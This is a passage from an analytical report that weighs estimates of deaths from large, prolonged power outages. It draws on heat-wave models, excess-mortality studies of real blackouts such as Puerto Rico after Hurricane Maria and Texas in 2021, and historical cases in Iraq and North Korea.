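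The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), released on 14 July 2026, is the latest public version of a more detailed internal assessment of the country's risks. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), published with it, describes a national power outage as unlikely but gives it the highest impact score, five out of five, or "catastrophic". Officials drew on the grid collapse in Spain and Portugal for this edition.

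A "catastrophic" rating cannot be converted into a number of deaths. Officials rate each risk on seven kinds of harm, including human welfare, essential services and the economy, and the worst of these determines the score. A blackout could therefore score five because it stops essential services, even if it kills few people. Five is also the highest score, so a pandemic in which half the population falls ill gets the same score as a national power outage. So does the loss of drinking water, which officials raised to five this year because of its effect on essential services.

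The register's blackout is also short. The 2023 edition predicted "loss of life" and gave a restoration time of up to seven days, according to Professional Security. The British method starts from a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of a risk after officials have excluded highly unlikely extremes. They would probably exclude a year-long national blackout. Pry's "up to 90 percent" includes such extremes, so the two worst cases would be different kinds of figure even if the scenarios matched.

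A 2010 Army War College workshop considered blackouts lasting more than a year. Cogan recorded the view that a long loss of power and communications could "disintegrate the social, agricultural, and governmental fabric" of the country. The workshop's chart of emergencies plotted the number of people affected against recovery time and had no axis for deaths.

### A blackout in a heat wave

Stone, Gronlund and colleagues (2023) made the most detailed calculation, for the shortest blackout, in *How Blackouts during Heat Waves Amplify Mortality and Morbidity Risk*. They estimated how many people would die if Atlanta, Detroit or Phoenix lost power during a five-day heat wave. For each city, they ranked the heat waves from 1980 to 2009 and used the one at the 90th percentile, which was severe but not the worst on record. In Phoenix this was 20 to 24 July 2006, when the temperature reached 45°C.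 They assumed that nobody would have power for the first 48 hours and that it would return over the next 72, starting with the homes nearest the substations.

Their calculation ran as follows:

1. A weather model estimated the temperature outdoors for each square kilometre of the city.
2. A building model turned this into temperatures inside houses and apartment blocks. With the power on, homes with central air conditioning stayed at 24°C. With it off, residents opened their windows whenever that would help.
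3. The researchers placed a synthetic population, matched to census data, in those buildings. When the power was on, survey data determined how long each person spent at home, at work, outdoors or in a car. During the blackout everyone stayed at home. Averaging the temperatures around each person gave that person's heat exposure.
4. They converted each person's exposure in the blackout into an equivalent outdoor temperature.
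5. They looked up that temperature on published curves that relate outdoor heat to deaths, multiplied the added risk by the normal death rate for people of the same age, sex and race, and added up the five days.

The fourth step is there because most research on heat deaths uses the temperature at a weather station, often at an airport, and no ready-made curve existed for the mixture of indoor and outdoor heat that the team had modelled. So they measured how much a person's exposure rose with each degree outdoors while the power was on, and then ran that relationship backwards:

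equivalent outdoor temperature = (exposure − a constant for that type of person) ÷ slope

The slope is the rise in exposure for each extra degree outdoors. The results were:

| City | Average exposure, power on | Average exposure, blackout | Heat deaths, power on | Heat deaths, blackout | Blackout deaths per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 25.9°C | 28.1°C | 2 | 6 | 1.4 |
| Detroit | 25.3°C | 26.9°C | 107 | 221 | 31 |
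| Phoenix | 26.3°C | 32.7°C | 19 | about 13,250 | 917 |

Detroit has the most deaths with the power on because only about half its homes have central air conditioning. In Phoenix, 99 percent of homes have it, so a blackout removes protection that nearly everyone relies on. The researchers also estimated that more than half the population of Phoenix, about 817,000 people, would need emergency care, and the city has fewer than 3,000 emergency beds.

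The researchers mistakenly wrote in the article that the death rate in Phoenix rose by about 700 percent, and news reports repeated the error. Their figures show a rise of about 700-fold, from 1.3 to 917 per 100,000. An increase of 700 percent would mean around 150 deaths.

### How far to trust the Phoenix figure

Officials in Arizona objected to the result when it came out. In The Copper Courier's *Researchers Applied Phoenix's 2006 Heat Wave to Today's Climate*, a manager at the utility Arizona Public Service said it planned for days of 117°F (47°C), kept an extra 15 percent of supply, and could import power from hundreds of miles away. Phoenix's head of emergency management said the city had plans for almost any incident. Brian Stone, who led the research, agreed that the combination was unlikely. He said the team had chosen Phoenix because they thought it was the most dangerous place,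 not the most likely one.

Most of this argument is about how likely the blackout is rather than how many people it would kill, but imported power could lower the toll if it shortened the blackout.

The researchers' own caveats affect the number of deaths more directly. Their model assumes that nobody drives somewhere cooler, officials evacuate no one, and no cooling centre runs on a generator. This could make the estimate too high, because many people would leave if only one region lost power. The estimate could also be too low. The curves come from years when hospitals had electricity and room for patients, so the real death rate among people with heatstroke might be higher. The model also counts only deaths from heat, not the effects of losing running water in a desert.

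The last two steps have a more serious problem. About 0.7 percent of the people in a city like Phoenix die in a normal year, or roughly 10 per 100,000 every five days. According to the published curve, deaths in Phoenix are 21 percent higher on a day that averages 40.6°C than on one that averages 33.3°C. Five such days would add about 2 deaths per 100,000, close to the 1.3 that the model gives with the power on. The blackout figure of 917 per 100,000 is about ninety times the normal number of deaths. Almost all of it comes from extending the curve beyond the temperatures at which anyone has counted deaths.

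The required extension is enormous. Stone and colleagues list the slope of the Phoenix curve as a rise of 0.054 in the natural logarithm of the risk per degree. If they extended the curve at that slope, a ninety-fold increase would require:

(ln 90 − ln 1.21) ÷ 0.054 ≈ 80°C

That is 80 degrees above 40.6°C, or an outdoor temperature of about 120°C. Equivalent temperatures would vary among residents, but the average increase can't be ninety-fold unless at least some people reach that level. Air conditioning probably explains how such temperatures got into the calculation. When nearly every home stays at 24°C whatever the weather, exposure barely changes with the outdoor temperature. The slope is therefore tiny, and dividing by it turns a 6-degree rise in exposure into a huge rise in equivalent outdoor temperature. The researchers had to cap each person's risk of death at 100 percent.

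The method is sound for small changes. Ibbetson, Simpson and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Exposure–Mortality Relationships for Indoor Heat*, proved that one extra degree indoors should be associated with more deaths than one extra degree outdoors, because indoor temperatures change less than outdoor temperatures. In English living rooms, the temperature rises by about 0.4 degrees for each degree outdoors. They cite a study of 364 Chinese districts in which deaths rose by 3.0 percent per degree outdoors and 5.5 percent per degree indoors. But their proof assumes that indoor temperatures exceed the danger threshold only slightly, and a blackout in Phoenix would violate that assumption.

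Using the Chinese indoor curve directly, with its threshold of 27.5°C, gives a very different answer for Phoenix:

1.055^(32.7 − 27.5) ≈ 1.32, or 32 percent more deaths

10 per 100,000 × 0.32 ≈ 3 per 100,000, or about 50 deaths in the city

This estimate is surely too low. An average exposure of 32.7°C includes much hotter homes and hours. Sweating also cools the body less as the air gets hotter, so the risk should rise faster at the extremes than in an ordinary summer.

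Stone and colleagues compared their estimate, that almost 1 percent of the whole city would die, with actual heat deaths among homeless people. In 2021 heat killed 130 of roughly 8,200 homeless people in the Phoenix area, or 1.6 percent, which they noted was of the same order. As they acknowledged, those deaths happened over a whole warm season. Spread evenly over five months, 1.6 percent comes to about 0.05 percent in five days, or around 750 deaths if people across the city died at that rate. Heat deaths are concentrated in the hottest weeks, so the figure for a severe heat wave could be several times higher. The comparison is also rough because homeless people are often in poor health but are more used to the heat and can sometimes reach a cooled building.

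A toll in the hundreds or low thousands is easier to defend than 13,250, though a higher one is possible if people are trapped indoors for days. The model is also very sensitive to indoor temperature. In a simulation with reflective roofs on every building, average exposure in Phoenix fell by 1.3 degrees and deaths fell by 66 percent. An error of about one degree in the building model could therefore change the toll about threefold.

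Measured effects in cooler places are much smaller. *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage* compared districts of the Tokyo area that lost power with districts that did not. Deaths from all causes were 11 percent higher in the first three days (95 percent confidence interval 2 to 22 percent), but the researchers warned that deaths in the affected districts may already have been rising. Tokyo's heat is far less dangerous than Phoenix's, so this does not refute the ninety-fold increase that Stone and colleagues found for Phoenix, though it fits better with the modest increases they found for Atlanta.

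### Where the spread comes from

| Estimate | People without power | Duration | Causes of death counted | Deaths | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pry, crediting the EMP Commission | 310 million | 1 year | Starvation, disease and social breakdown | Up to 279 million (90 percent) | Comparison with an earlier population |
| National Research Council | "Large regions" | Weeks or months | Heat and cold | Hundreds or thousands | Judgement, with no calculation shown |
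| Lloyd's | 93 million | Depends on the repair of 50 generators | Failure of health and safety systems | A rise in mortality, with no number | Scenario for insurers |
| UK government | Whole country | Up to 7 days (2023 edition) | Human welfare is one of seven kinds of harm | A score of 5 out of 5 | Scoring with expert review |
| Stone and colleagues, Phoenix | 1.4 million | 2 days, then 3 to restore | Heat | 13,250 (0.9 percent) | Model extended far beyond the data |
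| Stone and colleagues, Detroit | 0.7 million | 2 days, then 3 to restore | Heat | 221 (0.03 percent) | The same model |
| Stone and colleagues, Atlanta | 0.4 million | 2 days, then 3 to restore | Heat | 6 (0.001 percent) | The same model |

The widest gap is between Pry and the National Research Council. Splitting it into parts requires a guess at what the Council meant, so suppose that 50 million people lose power for 60 days and 5,000 of them die. Pry's toll is then about 56,000 times larger, and the gap breaks down like this:

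people without power: 310 million ÷ 50 million ≈ 6 times

duration: 365 days ÷ 60 days ≈ 6 times

deaths per person per day: (90 percent ÷ 365) ÷ (0.01 percent ÷ 60) ≈ 1,500 times

The death fraction differs by a factor of 9,000 (90 percent against 0.01 percent), and duration accounts for a factor of only 6. Because these factors multiply, a logarithmic scale is the fair way to divide the gap, and on that scale duration explains about a fifth of it. If the Council had only two weeks in mind, duration would explain about a third.

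This split assumes that deaths rise in proportion to time, and duration would explain more of the spread if they rose faster. But duration can't explain the differences between the three cities, where the blackouts are equally long and the death fraction varies about 650-fold. Most of the spread comes from the death fraction, which depends on what each estimator assumed would kill people and how much help would reach them. If Pry's blackout lasted two months instead of a year, with deaths at the same daily rate, the death fraction would still be about 15 percent, roughly 1,500 times the Council's.

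## Counting deaths in real blackouts

The death tolls compared so far were forecasts or judgements. Researchers have also counted deaths in real blackouts, from one of about ten hours in Spain and Portugal to one that lasted months in Puerto Rico. These counts can't directly test the 90 percent figure, but they show what fraction of people died in those blackouts and how much the result depends on the method.

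### Official counts and excess deaths

Governments usually count disaster deaths from death certificates. This works well when someone drowns or a roof falls on them, because the cause is obvious. But if a diabetic dies three weeks later because the pharmacy was shut and the insulin had spoiled, the certificate will probably give diabetes as the cause, and the death won't enter the official count.

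Counting excess deaths avoids this problem, because nobody has to decide why any one person died:

excess deaths = deaths recorded − deaths expected without the event

Statisticians call the expected number of deaths the baseline. They calculate it from earlier years in the same place and adjust for other influences on deaths, such as season, temperature, epidemics and population size. Deaths also vary by chance, so a careful estimate of extra deaths includes an interval, a range of values that fit the data reasonably well. If the interval includes zero, the data are consistent with no deaths from the event.

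Two teams have used this method on the blackout of 28 April 2025 in Spain and Portugal. Spain has a monitoring system that collects death notices from 4,128 civil registries and predicts how many deaths to expect each day. With this system, García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, compared the deaths on 28, 29 and 30 April with the prediction:

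3,630 recorded − 3,483 expected = 147 excess deaths

The prediction had a 95 percent interval of 3,300 to 3,665, so the excess could be anywhere from 35 fewer deaths than predicted to 330 more. The team also calculated the three-day excess for 162 days at the same time of year, in 2025 and five earlier years, and the blackout's excess ranked twelfth. Spain therefore has an excess this large in about one of every fourteen such periods, usually without a blackout.

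Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, estimated a baseline for each region from daily deaths in 2010 to 2024, adjusting for temperature, public holidays and Covid-19. They tested three models on the early months of 2025 and used the one that predicted best. They estimated 167 excess deaths in Spain over the same three days, with an interval of 28 to 300. They report this as a 2.4 percent increase, which is hard to reconcile with the other team's baseline of 3,483 deaths, since 167 is nearly 5 percent of that. In Portugal they estimated 6 excess deaths, with an interval of −65 to 73, so they found no measurable effect there.

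Over the full week, Spain's excess deaths fell to 72, with an interval of −202 to 319. One possible reason is that some of the people who died on 29 and 30 April were so frail that they would have died within days anyway, which epidemiologists call harvesting. A longer window also adds ordinary days, which makes a small effect harder to see. The teams also disagree about who was most at risk. García-García and colleagues found the largest excess among people aged 65 to 84, while Konstantinoudis and Riou found it among women aged 85 and over.

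The Spanish toll could be from almost zero to about 300. Officials in the two countries confirmed eight deaths, four of them from causes such as generator fumes and candle fires.

### New York, August 2003

The August 2003 blackout reached New York City at about 4:10 p.m., when temperatures were above 32°C. According to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*, some neighbourhoods had power again by early the next morning and the whole city had it by that evening. Most residents were therefore without power for about a day or less.

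In *Lights Out*, Anderson and Bell fitted a statistical model to the city's daily deaths from 1987 to 2005. The model accounted for weather, the day of the week, the season and long-term trends, and included a term for the blackout that measured how far deaths on those days departed from what the rest of the model predicted. Accidental deaths rose by 122 percent (interval 28 to 287 percent) and other deaths by 25 percent (12 to 41 percent), for a total of about 90 excess deaths in a city of some 8 million people.

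The blackout doesn't seem to have merely hastened deaths that would have happened soon anyway, because the risk of dying stayed slightly above normal for the rest of August. Wood seems to have had this blackout in mind when he told the Senate in 2005 that an ordinary large blackout would cause essentially no loss of life. New York's toll was small but well above zero, and nobody had measured it when he spoke.

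The people most exposed are fairly easy to identify. In 7.6 percent of New York households someone uses electrical medical equipment, such as an oxygen machine, and the share is nearly 17 percent in some neighbourhoods. The Health Department also found more deaths around two smaller local blackouts, in July 1999 and July 2006.

### Texas, February 2021

A winter storm overwhelmed the Texas grid in February 2021, and roughly 4.5 million homes and businesses lost power, many for days in freezing weather. State officials counted deaths using disaster forms, reports by the people who certify deaths, and their own reading of death certificates, according to the Texas Tribune (2021). As they worked through the records, the count rose from 151 in May to 210 in July and finally to 246, according to the Texas Tribune (2022). Officials classed 148 of these deaths as direct, 92 as indirect and 6 as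 possible. Close to two-thirds were from hypothermia.

Excess-death estimates are about three times as high. A BuzzFeed News analysis, reported by the Austin public radio station KUT (2021), estimated 702 excess deaths in the week ending 20 February, with a range of 426 to 978. Ariel Karlinsky, a statistician who had advised BuzzFeed, later separated out deaths from Covid-19 and estimated 814. He told state lawmakers that this number was "very, very preliminary" (KUT, 2022).

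BuzzFeed also looked at neighbouring states that the storm hit hard but that had less widespread outages, and found no spike in deaths there. This is good evidence that the cold alone did not kill these people, though the comparison is imperfect because temperature and housing quality vary from state to state.

The death fraction depends on how many people lost power, which is less certain than the number of customers. At about 2.5 people per customer:

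702 deaths ÷ 11 million people ≈ 6 per 100,000

The Texas rate is about six times the rate in the 1998 ice storm, although the ice-storm rate is based on an official count, which is probably too low. At the Texas rate, around 3,000 people in a population of 50 million would die, so deaths from a few days of severe cold could reach the National Research Council's range for a blackout of weeks or months.

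### Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria

Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017 and caused the longest blackout for which researchers have measured deaths in detail. *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (Kishore, Marqués and colleagues, 2018) found that in the 102 days to the end of December, the average household went 84 days without electricity, 68 without water and 41 without mobile phone coverage. In the most remote areas, 83 percent of households had no electricity throughout.

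The government counted 64 deaths from Hurricane María in Puerto Rico. *Ascertainment of the Estimated Excess Mortality from Hurricane María in Puerto Rico*, a George Washington University study requested by the governor, explains why the count was so low. The rules let officials count only deaths that the storm caused directly, such as those from flying debris, collapsing buildings and drowning. Most doctors had no training in certifying deaths after a disaster. Some thought the relevant section of the death certificate was asking for more medical detail, and a few worried about legal liability if they blamed the hurricane.

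The blackout also disrupted the counting. Registry offices lost power and staff went back to paper, and the average delay in registering a death rose from 12 days to 17. The forensic institute had to confirm each disaster death, which meant taking the body to San Juan or sending an examiner out. (Something similar happened in Spain in 2025, when the registries stopped sending death notices for a few days.)

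Several teams then made their own estimates, and the differences between them come almost entirely from method.

Alexis Santos-Lozada of Penn State University and a colleague compared each month's deaths with the historical average. They found 459 excess deaths in September, 564 in October and 116 in November, after which deaths returned to normal, according to KFF Health News' *After The Hurricane, Enduring Pain*. The three months total 1,139 excess deaths. *Use of death counts from vital statistics to calculate excess deaths* gives an earlier estimate of 1,085, based on preliminary records up to October.

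Cowan, Zavala and colleagues (2025), in *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria*, counted 18,510 deaths from 13 September 2017 to 31 March 2018, which was 1,650 more than the 16,860 between the same dates a year earlier.

**A model that allows for people leaving.** The Milken team used death records from July 2010 to August 2017 to predict deaths from September 2017 to February 2018, allowing for age, sex, season and how poor each municipality was. The result was:

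16,608 recorded − 13,633 expected = 2,975 excess deaths (interval 2,658 to 3,290)

This estimate is so much higher than 1,139 mainly because it accounts for migration. About 280,000 people, or 8 percent of the population, left the island between mid-September and mid-February. A smaller population should have fewer deaths, so a normal number of deaths in January could hide an excess. When the team ran the model assuming no extra migration, it gave about 1,200 deaths, according to a summary on the data-sharing site HydroShare.

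The interval of 2,658 to 3,290 excludes the estimate of 1,200, although the same team produced both from the same death records. The interval accounts for chance variation around one baseline, but not for the possibility that the baseline is wrong.

A rough check suggests that 2,975 may be a little high. An excess of 1,200 implies about 15,400 expected deaths. If all 8 percent had left on the first day and had been as likely to die as everyone else, expected deaths would have fallen to about 14,200 and the excess would be about 2,400. The actual adjustment should be smaller, because people left gradually and those who left were younger, with a median age of 25 in Kishore's survey, against 50 for those who stayed or died. However, Cowan and colleagues cite a review of the Maria estimates that put the toll at 3,000 to 3,500 after allowing for displacement, so 2,975 is not an outlier.

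Kishore and colleagues estimated deaths from a household survey, without the death records for the months after the storm, which the government had refused to share. In early 2018, students visited 3,299 randomly chosen homes and asked who had lived there and who had died. Of the 9,522 people in those homes, 38 had died between the hurricane and the end of 2017. The 2016 death rate would have predicted about 23. Each person in the survey represented about 320 people on the island, so the 15 additional deaths scaled up to an estimate of 4,645 extra deaths.

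The interval was 793 to 8,498, and the same arithmetic explains why it is so wide. The typical chance variation in a count of 38 is its square root, about 6. A 95 percent interval extends about twice that far on each side, or 12 deaths:

12 deaths × 320 ≈ 3,850

That is the distance from 4,645 to either end of the interval. One more or one fewer death in the survey would have changed the estimate by more than 300.

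The survey also missed people who had lived alone before they died, because nobody was left to answer the door. Correcting for this raised the estimate to 5,740. The result depends on the population figure too. According to the article, the team applied the death rate to the official 2016 population of about 3.4 million, but the published total and interval fit the survey's own population estimate of 3.03 million. With 3.4 million people, the same data would give about 5,200 deaths before the correction.

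Many news reports gave the toll as 4,645. In a Q&A, the Harvard FXB Center (2018), where some of the researchers worked, wrote that "We do not know exactly how many people died" and stressed the range instead. The survey is strong evidence that 64 was far too low, but it can't distinguish between 1,200, 3,000 and 5,000.

None of these counts includes people who left the island and died elsewhere. The University of Toronto's *New study shows higher death toll among Puerto Ricans following Hurricane Maria* reports 514 additional deaths among people of Puerto Rican origin in the United States from October 2017 to March 2018. Some of them may have been patients who had moved to get care.

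### The blackout or the hurricane?

Maria also flooded homes, blocked roads and wrecked clinics, so some of the deaths would have happened even if the power had stayed on. Relatives in Kishore's survey blamed nearly one in ten of the deaths after the storm directly on the hurricane. That is three or four of the 38 deaths, of which only about 15 were excess, so direct deaths could be about a quarter of the excess. The official count of 64, mostly direct deaths, is only 2 percent of the Milken total. The survey numbers are very small and the researchers couldn't check the relatives' accounts, so the true share could be between these two figures or outside them.

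The relatives blamed another third of the deaths on delayed or interrupted medical care. The death certificates fit this explanation. Cowan and colleagues found that, compared with the year before, the risk of dying rose by 43 percent for sepsis, 23 percent for Alzheimer's disease, 18 percent for heart disease and 15 percent for diabetes. Most of these illnesses get worse quickly without medicines, clean water, cooling or regular nursing. Cancer deaths hardly changed. But both blocked roads and power cuts can keep patients from getting care, so the causes of death don't show which was responsible.

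Comparing nursing homes that went through the same storm better separates the effects of the outage from those of the storm, because some homes lost power and others did not. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* examined Florida homes after Hurricane Irma in September 2017. Residents of homes that lost power were about 25 percent more likely to die in the first week and about 10 percent more likely over 30 days. *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* (Downer, Holland and colleagues, 2025) followed 45,439 long-term residents in Texas through the 2021 storm. Weekly mortality was significantly higher in homes that lost power or water.

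These comparisons are the clearest evidence that losing power itself kills people. But the homes that lost power may have been in places where the storm was worse, and the residents are much frailer than the general population.

### Scaling the counts up

Setting the four blackouts side by side, with the best estimate for each, gives:

| Blackout | Time without power | People without power | Excess deaths | Deaths per 100,000 |
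|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 2025 | About 10 hours | 45 million | 167 | 0.4 |
| New York City, 2003 | About a day | 8 million | 90 | 1.1 |
| Texas, 2021 | Up to several days | 11 million | 702 | 6 |
| Puerto Rico, 2017–18 | 84 days on average by the end of 2017 | 3.3 million | 2,975 | 89 |

The share of the population that dies rises with the length of the blackout, but the daily death rate doesn't obviously rise. The Milken team estimated 2,098 deaths in Puerto Rico up to the end of December, or 63 per 100,000 people. Over 84 days, that is about 0.75 per 100,000 per day, which is less than New York's rate in its one-day blackout. Puerto Rico's first three months therefore show no sign of the sudden acceleration that the worst forecasts depend on.

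Maria is the usual starting point for scaling up, because it lasted longest:

2,975 deaths ÷ 3.3 million people ≈ 0.09 percent

0.09 percent × 340 million people ≈ 306,000 deaths

This is the number of Americans who would die if the whole country suffered as Puerto Rico did. The choice of Maria count changes it a great deal:

| Maria count | Deaths | Scaled to 340 million people (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
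| Official | 64 | 6,500 |
| Monthly averages (Santos-Lozada) | 1,139 | 120,000 |
| Milken, nobody extra leaves | About 1,200 | 120,000 |
| Previous year (Cowan and colleagues) | 1,650 | 170,000 |
| Milken, allowing for people leaving | 2,975 | 300,000 |
| Survey (Kishore and colleagues) | 4,645 | 470,000 (80,000 to 870,000) |

All of these estimates are too high for a blackout alone because they include deaths from storm damage. If the hurricane itself caused a quarter of the 2,975 deaths, the scaled figure would drop to about 230,000.

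Duration works the other way, because the average Puerto Rican household had power again long before a year was up. Using the deaths up to December and the average of 84 days without power, the toll for a full year would be:

2,098 ÷ 3.3 million × (365 ÷ 84) ≈ 0.27 percent, or about 930,000 Americans

This assumes that deaths keep accumulating at the same rate, and the Maria studies differ on whether they do. The Milken team found nearly 900 more excess deaths in January and February, while Santos-Lozada found that deaths were back to normal by December. Applying the percentage rise in deaths to a full year gives a similar result. Deaths were 22 percent above the baseline in Puerto Rico, and non-accidental deaths in New York rose by 25 percent. About 3 million Americans die in a normal year, so a 25 percent rise that lasted all year would mean some 750,000 extra deaths, or 0.2 percent of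 the population.

The strongest reason to think that even these figures are too low is what Pry called "the edge effect". He explained it to Kyl in a 2005 question session recorded by the Senate Judiciary Committee. When Hurricane Andrew hit Florida in 1992, he said, people in eight counties had no food, water or communications, and order broke down until the National Guard arrived. But the rest of the country was unharmed and could send help in from the edges. He said New York recovered quickly in 2003 for the same reason, and because only the power grid had failed. In a national collapse there would be no edge, or only a distant one at the borders and ports.

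Pry was right about this, and it applies to every blackout in the table. Puerto Rico received food, fuel, generators and repair crews from the mainland, and 280,000 people could leave for places where the hospitals worked. Help explains why fewer than one person in a thousand died even though households went an average of 68 days without water.

Researchers cannot tell from these studies how many deaths the edge effect prevented, because they have no comparable blackout without it. If 0.27 percent of the population would die in a full year with outside help, losing that help would have to multiply deaths about fourfold to reach 1 percent, 37-fold to reach 10 percent, and more than 300-fold to reach 90 percent.

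## Learning from countries that lost power and fuel for months or years

No modern country has lost all its electricity for a year. The nearest cases are Iraq, where American-led forces bombed the power system in 1991, and North Korea and Cuba, which lost most of their subsidised fuel when the Soviet Union collapsed. None of them had a rich mainland sending help from the first weeks, as Puerto Rico did. War, sanctions and government policy also killed people, so the loss of energy can't explain all of the deaths.

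### Iraq after the 1991 bombing

Iraq had a modern grid before the 1991 Gulf War. *Strategic Attack of National Electrical Systems* (Griffith, 1994) reports that 19 stations generated most of its power and that peak demand used only slightly more than half of its capacity. Coalition aircraft bombed 28 power plants, along with transformers and switching yards, and the national grid was down within the first week, according to Musings on Iraq's *The 1991 Gulf War* (2016). A United Nations team that visited in March reported that the bombing had returned Iraq to "a pre-industrial age".

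Iraq in 1991 came closer than any other country has to the damage the EMP Commission's members described, but its blackout was much shorter. By late summer engineers had restored supply to about 68 percent of the 1990 peak, according to the International Study Team's *Health and Welfare in Iraq after the Gulf Crisis* (1991). The team's 87 researchers toured the country's thirty largest cities in August and September. They found that the repairs depended on salvaged parts, which had run out.

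They also saw failures in one system causing failures in others. Only one of the 18 water treatment plants they inspected was running at full capacity. Sewage treatment had stopped in Baghdad and the south for lack of electricity, and raw sewage was flowing into rivers where some people collected drinking water. Tests found heavy bacterial contamination in 106 of 158 household water samples. Cholera and typhoid were epidemic, and hospitals had little or no rehydration fluid. But the team blamed the state of the water plants mainly on shortages of chlorine and spare parts, so restoring power alone would not have fixed them.

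Food was already short in Iraq before the bombing began in January 1991. Iraq imported roughly 70 percent of its food (Dyson and Cetorelli, *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq*, 2017), and the UN imposed sanctions when Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The government's monthly allocation of staple foods fell from 343,000 tons in September 1990 to 135,000 tons in January 1991, according to MERIP's *Report of the UN Mission to Assess Humanitarian Needs in Iraq* (1991).

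The Study Team measured child deaths by asking women in 271 clusters of households when each of their children was born and, if the child had died, when. Ascherio, Chase and colleagues (1992), in *Effect of the Gulf War on infant and child mortality in Iraq*, reported that children under five were 3.2 times as likely to die after the war began as before it (95 percent confidence interval 2.8 to 3.7). They estimated 46,900 extra child deaths from January to August 1991, equal to about 0.25 percent of Iraq's population.

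Child death rates rose 5.3-fold in the north but only 1.7-fold in Baghdad, even though Baghdad is Iraq's largest city and depended heavily on pumped water. The north had a Kurdish uprising and a mass flight of refugees, and the government's food rations did not reach the areas it no longer controlled. Baghdad had rations, and its water supply had improved by the summer. This suggests the collapse of order and food distribution killed more children than the loss of electricity did.

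The survey covered only children. Daponte (1993), in *A Case Study in Estimating Casualties from War and Its Aftermath*, extended it to all ages. She used model life tables, which give the death rates that usually go with a particular level of infant mortality. At the pre-war level of 37 infant deaths per 1,000 births, Iraq would have had about 110,000 deaths from all causes in 1991. At the survey's post-war level of 93, it would have had about 111,000 more:

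111,000 ÷ 18.4 million people ≈ 0.6 percent

The survey had no data on adults, so the roughly 41,000 deaths she estimated among people aged 15 and over depend entirely on the tables, which describe populations in ordinary times. The US Census Bureau used a higher pre-war level of infant mortality and a lower post-war one, and estimated 70,000 deaths, or 0.4 percent.

Griffith also gives a figure of 70,000 but attributes these deaths to the lack of electricity. He took it from William Arkin, a military analyst working with Greenpeace. According to *Toting the Casualties of War*, Daponte estimated about 70,000 deaths while she worked at the Census Bureau, but her estimate covered damage to hospitals, medical supplies and water systems as well as the grid. If these figures all come from the same estimate, someone later attributed all the deaths to the loss of electricity. Griffith says some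 estimates were as high as 170,000, or 0.9 percent.

Even a perfect count of deaths would not show how many of the dead would have lived if the power had stayed on. Daponte (2007), in *Wartime estimates of Iraqi civilian casualties*, wrote that separating the effects of war from those of sanctions in Iraq can be impossible. *Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality*, a comparison across many countries, concludes that sanctions harm health about as much as armed conflict does.

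The true toll may also have been much lower than the 1992 paper suggested. Dyson and Cetorelli compared it with three large surveys from 2004, 2006 and 2011, in which women gave full histories of their children's births and deaths. All three showed only a slight rise in child mortality between 1990 and 1991. Dyson and Cetorelli think that the 1991 survey probably understated child mortality before the war and overstated it afterwards. The survey put the rise at 85 deaths per 1,000 births. If the real rise was 10 per 1,000 (an assumption, since they give no figure for "slight"), the estimates shrink in proportion:

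46,900 × 10 ÷ 85 ≈ 5,500 child deaths

111,000 × 10 ÷ 85 ≈ 13,000 deaths at all ages, or 0.07 percent

That is probably too low, because older women tend to leave out children who died long ago. A fair range for Iraq in 1991 is therefore about 0.07 to 0.9 percent, which includes the effects of everything from a few weeks of total blackout to the war's refugee crisis.

### North Korea's famine

North Korea lost its fuel more slowly, and its case shows how an energy shortage affects farming over several years. *Global energy crunch* (Friedrichs, 2010) describes a highly urbanised country whose farms depended on tractors, electric irrigation pumps and heavy fertiliser use. In 1990 it used about twice as much energy per person as China. Russia stopped subsidising its exports to North Korea in 1991, and by 1993 those exports had fallen by 90 percent.

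The shortage then fed on itself:

1. Without fuel, tractors stopped and trucks could not carry supplies to farms or food to cities.
2. Mines could not ship enough coal to the power stations, so electricity became unreliable.
3. Electric railways and irrigation pumps ran only intermittently, which cut coal deliveries further.
4. Fertiliser plants, which used coal both as fuel and as a raw material, ran short too.
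5. Farmers brought back oxen, which ate food that people needed, and families burned plant matter for heat, which left the soil poorer.

North Korea's fertiliser use fell by more than 80 percent between 1989 and 1998, and its rice and maize harvest fell by almost half between 1991 and 1998. Those losses are at least as large as Moersdorf and colleagues' model predicted for the later years of a world without industry. North Korea still had some fuel, which supports the researchers' suspicion that their estimates were too low. But floods and drought also reduced the harvests. The Association for Asian Studies' *North Korea's 1990s Famine in Historical Perspective* treats the August 1995 floods, which may have covered a quarter of the rice paddies, as the immediate cause of the famine. Hayes, Von Hippel and Williams, in *Fuel and Famine*, regard the energy shortage as an immediate cause of the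 decline in farming.

Estimates of the death toll differ more than tenfold. The death fractions in the table are based on the 1993 census population of 21.2 million, which Robinson, Lee and colleagues report in *Famine, Mortality, and Migration*.

| Source of estimate | Deaths | Death fraction |
|---|---|---|
| North Korean government | 220,000 | 1 percent |
| Later reconstruction from the 1993 and 2008 censuses | 240,000 to 420,000 | 1 to 2 percent |
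| Goodkind and West | 600,000 to 1 million | 3 to 5 percent |
| South Korean government | 2 million | 9 percent |
| Interviews with refugees, publicised by aid groups | About 3 million | 14 percent |
| Andrew Natsios, former US disaster coordinator | 2.5 to 3.5 million | 12 to 17 percent |

In *The North Korean Famine and Its Demographic Impact*, Goodkind and West (2001) found that their two initial sources of death statistics contradicted each other, and turned to less direct evidence. Natsios's range comes from the Wilson Center's *How Did the North Korean Famine Happen*.

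Much of the disagreement comes from researchers applying one set of interviews to different shares of the population. Hansch explains in *Five Illustrations of Uncertainty* that Robinson and colleagues estimated an average death rate of 43 per 1,000 people a year from 1995 to 1997, but only for one part of the country. Hansch took 20 per 1,000 as normal, which leaves 69 extra deaths per 1,000 over the three years. He applied that to about a third of the population and got roughly 450,000 deaths. Natsios applied the death rates to everyone and got 2.4 million, which Hansch called arbitrary.

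The normal death rate matters as much as the area. Applying Hansch's 69 per 1,000 to 22 million people gives only about 1.5 million deaths. To reach 2.4 million, the normal rate would have to be about 7 per 1,000:

(43 − 7) × 3 years = 108 per 1,000

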